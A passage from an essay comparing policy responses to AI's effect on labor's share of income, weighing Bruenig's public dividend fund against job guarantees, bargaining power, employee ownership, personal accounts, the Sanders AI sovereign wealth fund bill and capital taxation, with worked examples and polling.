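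Autor and Kausik expected wages to fall too if labor's share falls because companies have gained the power to overcharge, so Bruenig's point about competing models matters to workers as well as investors. Even if the average wage rises, people whose jobs AI takes can still lose out, and they would still need the benefits he supports.

### Labor's share so far

The official US labor share is at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest report on it, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, gives an early estimate of 52.9% for the same quarter, which was already the lowest in a series that begins in 1947.

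Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported a broader measure, Commerce Department data on employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The percentage is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

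Much of the decline came before the current AI systems. Autor and Kausik cited official data in which labor's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Their figures may not be fully comparable with the latest figure, but those systems can't explain a fall of more than nine points that had already happened. Economists have offered other explanations, including globalization and weaker unions.

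AI could now be adding to the decline in labor's share, though part of that effect may be misleading. The official measures include depreciation, so chips that go out of date quickly can lower labor's share without making their owners richer.

Productivity figures show little sign yet of an automation boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 that is close to the average since the late 1940s. Machines can still replace workers without adding much output, for example if they do the same job only slightly more cheaply. That would be a problem for Bruenig's argument. He expects productive technology to make redistribution easier, but in this case workers would lose wages and the country would have little extra income to share.

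## Rival answers to the same problem

Bruenig accepts the technology as it is and would change who receives the income from it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) would rather change the technology itself. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable, and give the example of aircraft mechanics, whose median pay was $79,000 in 2024.

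One hypothetical AI tool guides untrained people through an aircraft inspection, so airlines no longer need trained mechanics and the pay for the job falls. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, which makes them more useful but also lets beginners compete with veterans. A third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, work that almost nobody does yet. The economists consider only the third kind of technology, which creates new tasks, clearly good for workers. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

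Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that companies build too many tools that replace expertise, partly because these tools are more profitable and partly because AI researchers prize machines that outdo people at everything. They suggest tax changes, stronger competition policy and public investment in AI for health care and education.

The case for protecting wages is strong as long as wages are much larger than any likely dividend. The mechanic earns about 46 times the $1,700 a year that a $10 trillion version of Bruenig's fund would pay him. Bruenig could answer that new tasks don't stay safe from automation. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of this. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them. Workers would still receive a dividend if a machine took over their jobs. The economists also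 expect AI to work better as an assistant than as a replacement because it makes mistakes, but that argument weakens as the systems become more reliable.

### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labor movement, blames employers' power over workers. In its view, technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, and policies and institutions determine who gets the gains. Bruenig would agree with much of that. But the institute wants to raise wages through bargaining, while he concentrates on benefits and ownership.

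The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* proposes making it easier to form unions and bargain over how employers use AI. Employers would have to disclose their monitoring and automated decisions, and couldn't let software fire someone without human involvement. The plan also calls for better unemployment insurance and very low unemployment, so that workers can leave bad jobs. A union could do something about a boss who tracks a packer's every movement, which a dividend would do little to change.

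Unions have less bargaining power when the employer can replace the workers. In the earlier example, a warehouse could replace a $40,000 packer with a $30,000 machine. A union might win a contract that forbids the replacement, but without such a contract, any wage above $30,000 gives the warehouse a reason to lease the machine.

The institute's economists seem to accept this limit. Asked what to do if AI does cause unprecedented job loss, they answered that "ownership has to be redistributed". But they described their level of alarm as "pretty low", so they disagree with Bruenig largely about how disruptive AI will be.

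### Jobs or dividends

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, expects much more disruption. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) proposed a tax on AI companies based on the tokens their models process and the computing power they use. The money would pay for a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. Casar would adjust the tax rate so that the program creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them.

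Casar pointed out that the tax system already favors machines. An insurer owes about $4,600 in payroll taxes on a claims clerk's $60,000 salary but none on an AI system. He also welcomed the possibility that his tax would slow the adoption of AI, whereas Bruenig told Tarnoff in 2017 that governments shouldn't discourage automation.

A tax on computing would also raise little money for each job lost. In the earlier example, the AI system that replaced the clerk used $5,000 of computing. A 100% tax would raise $5,000 and still leave the insurer far better off without the clerk. If a public job costs $75,000 a year, the government would need the tax from replacing 15 clerks to pay for one such job. It would collect more from AI use that replaces nobody, but most of the savings would still go to the insurer's shareholders and customers, where a tax on computing can't easily reach them. Public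 ownership across the whole stock market would reach the shareholders' part.

The $75,000 figure comes from Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling rejects universal basic income, universal grants of capital and funds like Alaska's because they would spend the gains from AI on equal payments regardless of need. He wants to spend the money on "double dignity jobs", decent jobs that also help other people live with dignity. Millions of Americans with disabilities lack individual help, and eight million students attend schools without a counselor. Sperling sees no reason to accept mass joblessness while so much useful work goes undone.

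This is a serious objection to a dividend. A $10 trillion fund that paid out $400 billion a year could instead pay for more than five million of Sperling's jobs. Both men have other help in mind for displaced workers, but spending a public fund's income on Sperling's jobs would do much more than Bruenig's dividend for someone who wants to work and can't find a job.

Sperling's deeper objection is that work gives people purpose and a way to contribute. Bruenig had answered a version of this in his 2017 essay on the income of the top 1%. If income without work destroys meaning, he asked, "Where does the 1% get its meaning"? For centuries, society has paid out about a third of its income this way without falling apart. He concluded that anyone who objects to a dividend for everyone but not to dividends for the rich can't really be objecting to passive income.

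This is a good reply to people who think unearned money is corrupting, but it doesn't do much for someone who has lost a job he valued. By Bruenig's figures, the top 1% received slightly more from labor than from capital in 2015, so as a group they are not a good example of life without work. Those who don't work have usually chosen not to, and they have the money and connections to do something else. A translator whose customers have switched to AI didn't choose to stop working, and a check doesn't restore the use of a skill that took her years to acquire.

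A public job wouldn't necessarily give it back either. If the government offers the translator work as a care assistant, she regains a wage, colleagues and a reason to get up, but not her profession. Some people would welcome such a job and others would prefer the money. Bruenig's dividend would at least let her choose, provided that there were jobs to choose from and the dividend were enough to live on, which $1,700 a year is not.

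### Who should hold the shares

Richard Freeman wants workers to own the robots. In his IZA World of Labor article, he considered pension funds and private investments but preferred employee ownership, in which workers receive shares, stock options or part of the profits. He wrote that firms that do this perform better on average because their employees work harder and smarter. He also doubted that governments would redistribute enough, and Alaska's reduced dividend supports his doubt.

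Employee ownership is risky for workers because it ties their wages and savings to the same company. If a packer owns $20,000 of shares in his warehouse and a competitor with better robots drives it out of business, he loses both. The plan also leaves out people who have no job, or who work for a school or hospital that has no shares. And an AI company with a few thousand employees could replace workers across the economy while sharing its profits only with its own staff. A common fund would include all of these people, so these objections fit Bruenig's argument, though he didn't make them against Freeman.

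Personal accounts avoid some of these problems. Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, argued for "universal basic capital", which gives each person their own investments. He wanted to build on a federal program that puts $1,000 into accounts for young children and invests it across the market until they turn 18. A yearly levy of 1% on the market value of big technology companies, payable in shares, could sustain the program. The government would only collect the levy and pass it on, so Gardels called the idea "not statist, but individualist".

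But families can add up to $5,000 a year. If the investments return 7% a year, a child with only the government's deposit will have about $3,400 at 18, while one whose parents add the maximum every year will have about $173,000. The accounts give everyone some capital but do little to reduce its concentration.

| | Employee ownership | Personal accounts | Bruenig's common fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
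| Risk | Mostly one company, often the worker's own employer | The whole market, but a crash can come just when someone needs the money | The whole market, with payouts averaged over five years |
| Can people sell? | It depends on the plan | Yes, once the account matures | No |
| Who controls the shares? | Workers, or a trust acting for them | Usually professional managers | The government |

With the right to sell, someone can use the money for a house or a business, and a future Congress would find it harder to take away. But people who are short of money will sell first, and wealthier people will buy. Bruenig's design prevents this by making each citizen's share impossible to sell, but it leaves the payout to politicians. For someone worried about decades of automation, I think a permanent income is worth more than a sum that may be gone by the age of 25.

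### A fund that owns only AI companies

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which goes much further than Bruenig's 2018 plan within one industry. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Bruenig's one-time levy would take three shares from the same company. A company like Google would have to separate out its AI business, and the fund would own half of that business.

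Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that a 5% payout could provide more than $1,000 a person. That would take about $350 billion a year, and it's unclear where the cash would come from. Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on company dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms aren't profitable yet. Wilkins and Tucker support public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), but they expect only tens of billions of dollars a year. If the dividends came to $50 billion, each American would get about $150.

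Wilkins and Tucker care more about control. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose board members, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Voters currently have no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic designs its models. Wilkins and Tucker quoted Bruenig's view that owning shares gives government "more fine-tuned control", which matches his 2018 argument for using a fund's votes. It's unclear from the quotation whether he would want a fund that owns only AI companies.

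Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists Sanders's three reasons for the fund. Two of them, public influence and public income, are also Bruenig's reasons for social ownership. The third is that AI companies trained their models on everyone's writing and art and owe something in return. Bruenig's argument doesn't need this claim, because a warehouse robot would move income from the packer to the robot's owner even if it hadn't been trained on anyone's work.

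His argument also points toward a broader fund. If competition keeps AI cheap, as he expects, much of the gain will go to companies that use it, such as the insurer that no longer pays a clerk. Sanders's fund would own none of the insurer. His fund would do better than a market-wide one if AI developers or chipmakers took most of the profits, and it would reach private companies that a fund built from listed shares might miss. But nobody knows who will take most of the profits, and a fund that owns a little of everything doesn't depend on predicting that correctly.

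Some of the opposition came from the left. The economist Dean Baker, a self-described big fan of Sanders, wrote National Memo's *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fun* (2026). He thought AI stocks were probably in a massive bubble. He noted that Nvidia was worth roughly 20% of US GDP at its peak, while Microsoft peaked at less than 6% in the bubble of the late 1990s. The fund would receive its shares free, so the public wouldn't lose any money it had paid in if the shares crashed, but a crash would still do harm if Congress had come to rely on the payout for health care or housing.

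In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, Kimball (2026) warned that the government would gain major control over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could rescue a company with other money. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) made the related objection that a government that profits from AI companies has reasons to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI where it does harm. Bruenig's fund would have a milder version of this problem because it would also own the AI companies' customers and competitors, so it would gain less from favoring one industry. It would still profit when companies in general underpay their workers.

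I find the bill's treatment of new investment more worrying. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the fund and private owners each hold half of a company worth $100 million, and the company sells $10 million of new shares to build a data center. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $110 million and the fund's half is worth $55 million. The new investors hold $10 million, which leaves the original private owners with $45 million, $5 million less than before. They break even only if the data center is worth $20 million. Companies could avoid this by borrowing, but many worthwhile projects would look bad to anyone who had to sell shares to pay for them.

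### Taxing capital without owning it

The government can also leave the shares in private hands and tax the profits. In the earlier example, where automation raised capital income from 30 to 60, a 25% tax on that income would bring in 7.5 before automation and 15 after, the same as owning a quarter of all capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, considered both taxation and ownership of capital across scenarios that differ in growth, job loss and capital's share. They stressed how uncertain all of these are. A profits tax and a public fund both work fairly well under that uncertainty, because each collects more if capital income rises.

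A tax can also spare new investment. If a company can deduct the full cost of a $100 machine at once, a 25% tax saves it $25 when it buys the machine and then takes a quarter of what the machine earns. The government has in effect paid for a quarter of the machine. Under Sanders's rule for new shares, the fund gets half without paying anything.

When a company has large prospects but no profits, a levy in shares gives the public a stake immediately, while a profits tax collects nothing. Scholars writing for the LPE Project have proposed a share tax on AI firms. They argued that the government needn't collect taxes in cash, citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

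Baker's alternative falls between taxing companies and owning them. He would have every company hand over non-voting shares in proportion to the tax rate, so a 25% tax would mean 25% of the shares. This is very close to Bruenig's mandatory share issues, except that it would cover the whole economy and the shares would carry no votes. Bruenig would object to giving up the votes. Someone who mainly wants the income to reach everyone, and who worries about politicians on company boards, might prefer Baker's version.

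Bruenig relies on taxes to build the public fund, so taxation and public ownership are closer in his work than his enthusiasm for such funds suggests.

### What the public prefers

In opinion polls, the public seems to side with Sperling on jobs and Sanders on ownership. Bruenig opened his 2026 essay with a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm. It found that 54% of Americans wanted to deal with unemployment from AI by "creating good-paying jobs", while 17% favored "direct income support". It also found that 49% supported a special tax on people who profit from AI. Bruenig objected less to these answers than to the assumption that AI requires new policies, because he thought ordinary social democratic ones would be enough.

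The wording is another reason for caution. "Good-paying" makes the jobs sound attractive, and "direct income support" doesn't specify how much money people would get or for how long. Unemployment insurance is also direct income support, and using that term might have drawn a different answer.

Schena (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Schena described such a fund as investing "surplus state revenues" for savings and stability. If respondents saw that description, it may have raised support, because it sounds safer than a fund holding only AI stocks.

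The two results are compatible. Someone can want a job for a displaced clerk and also want the public to own part of the company that displaced him, and a public fund could help pay for the job. Neither result shows whether people would rather spend the fund's income on equal checks or on jobs for displaced workers, which is where Bruenig and Sperling disagree.
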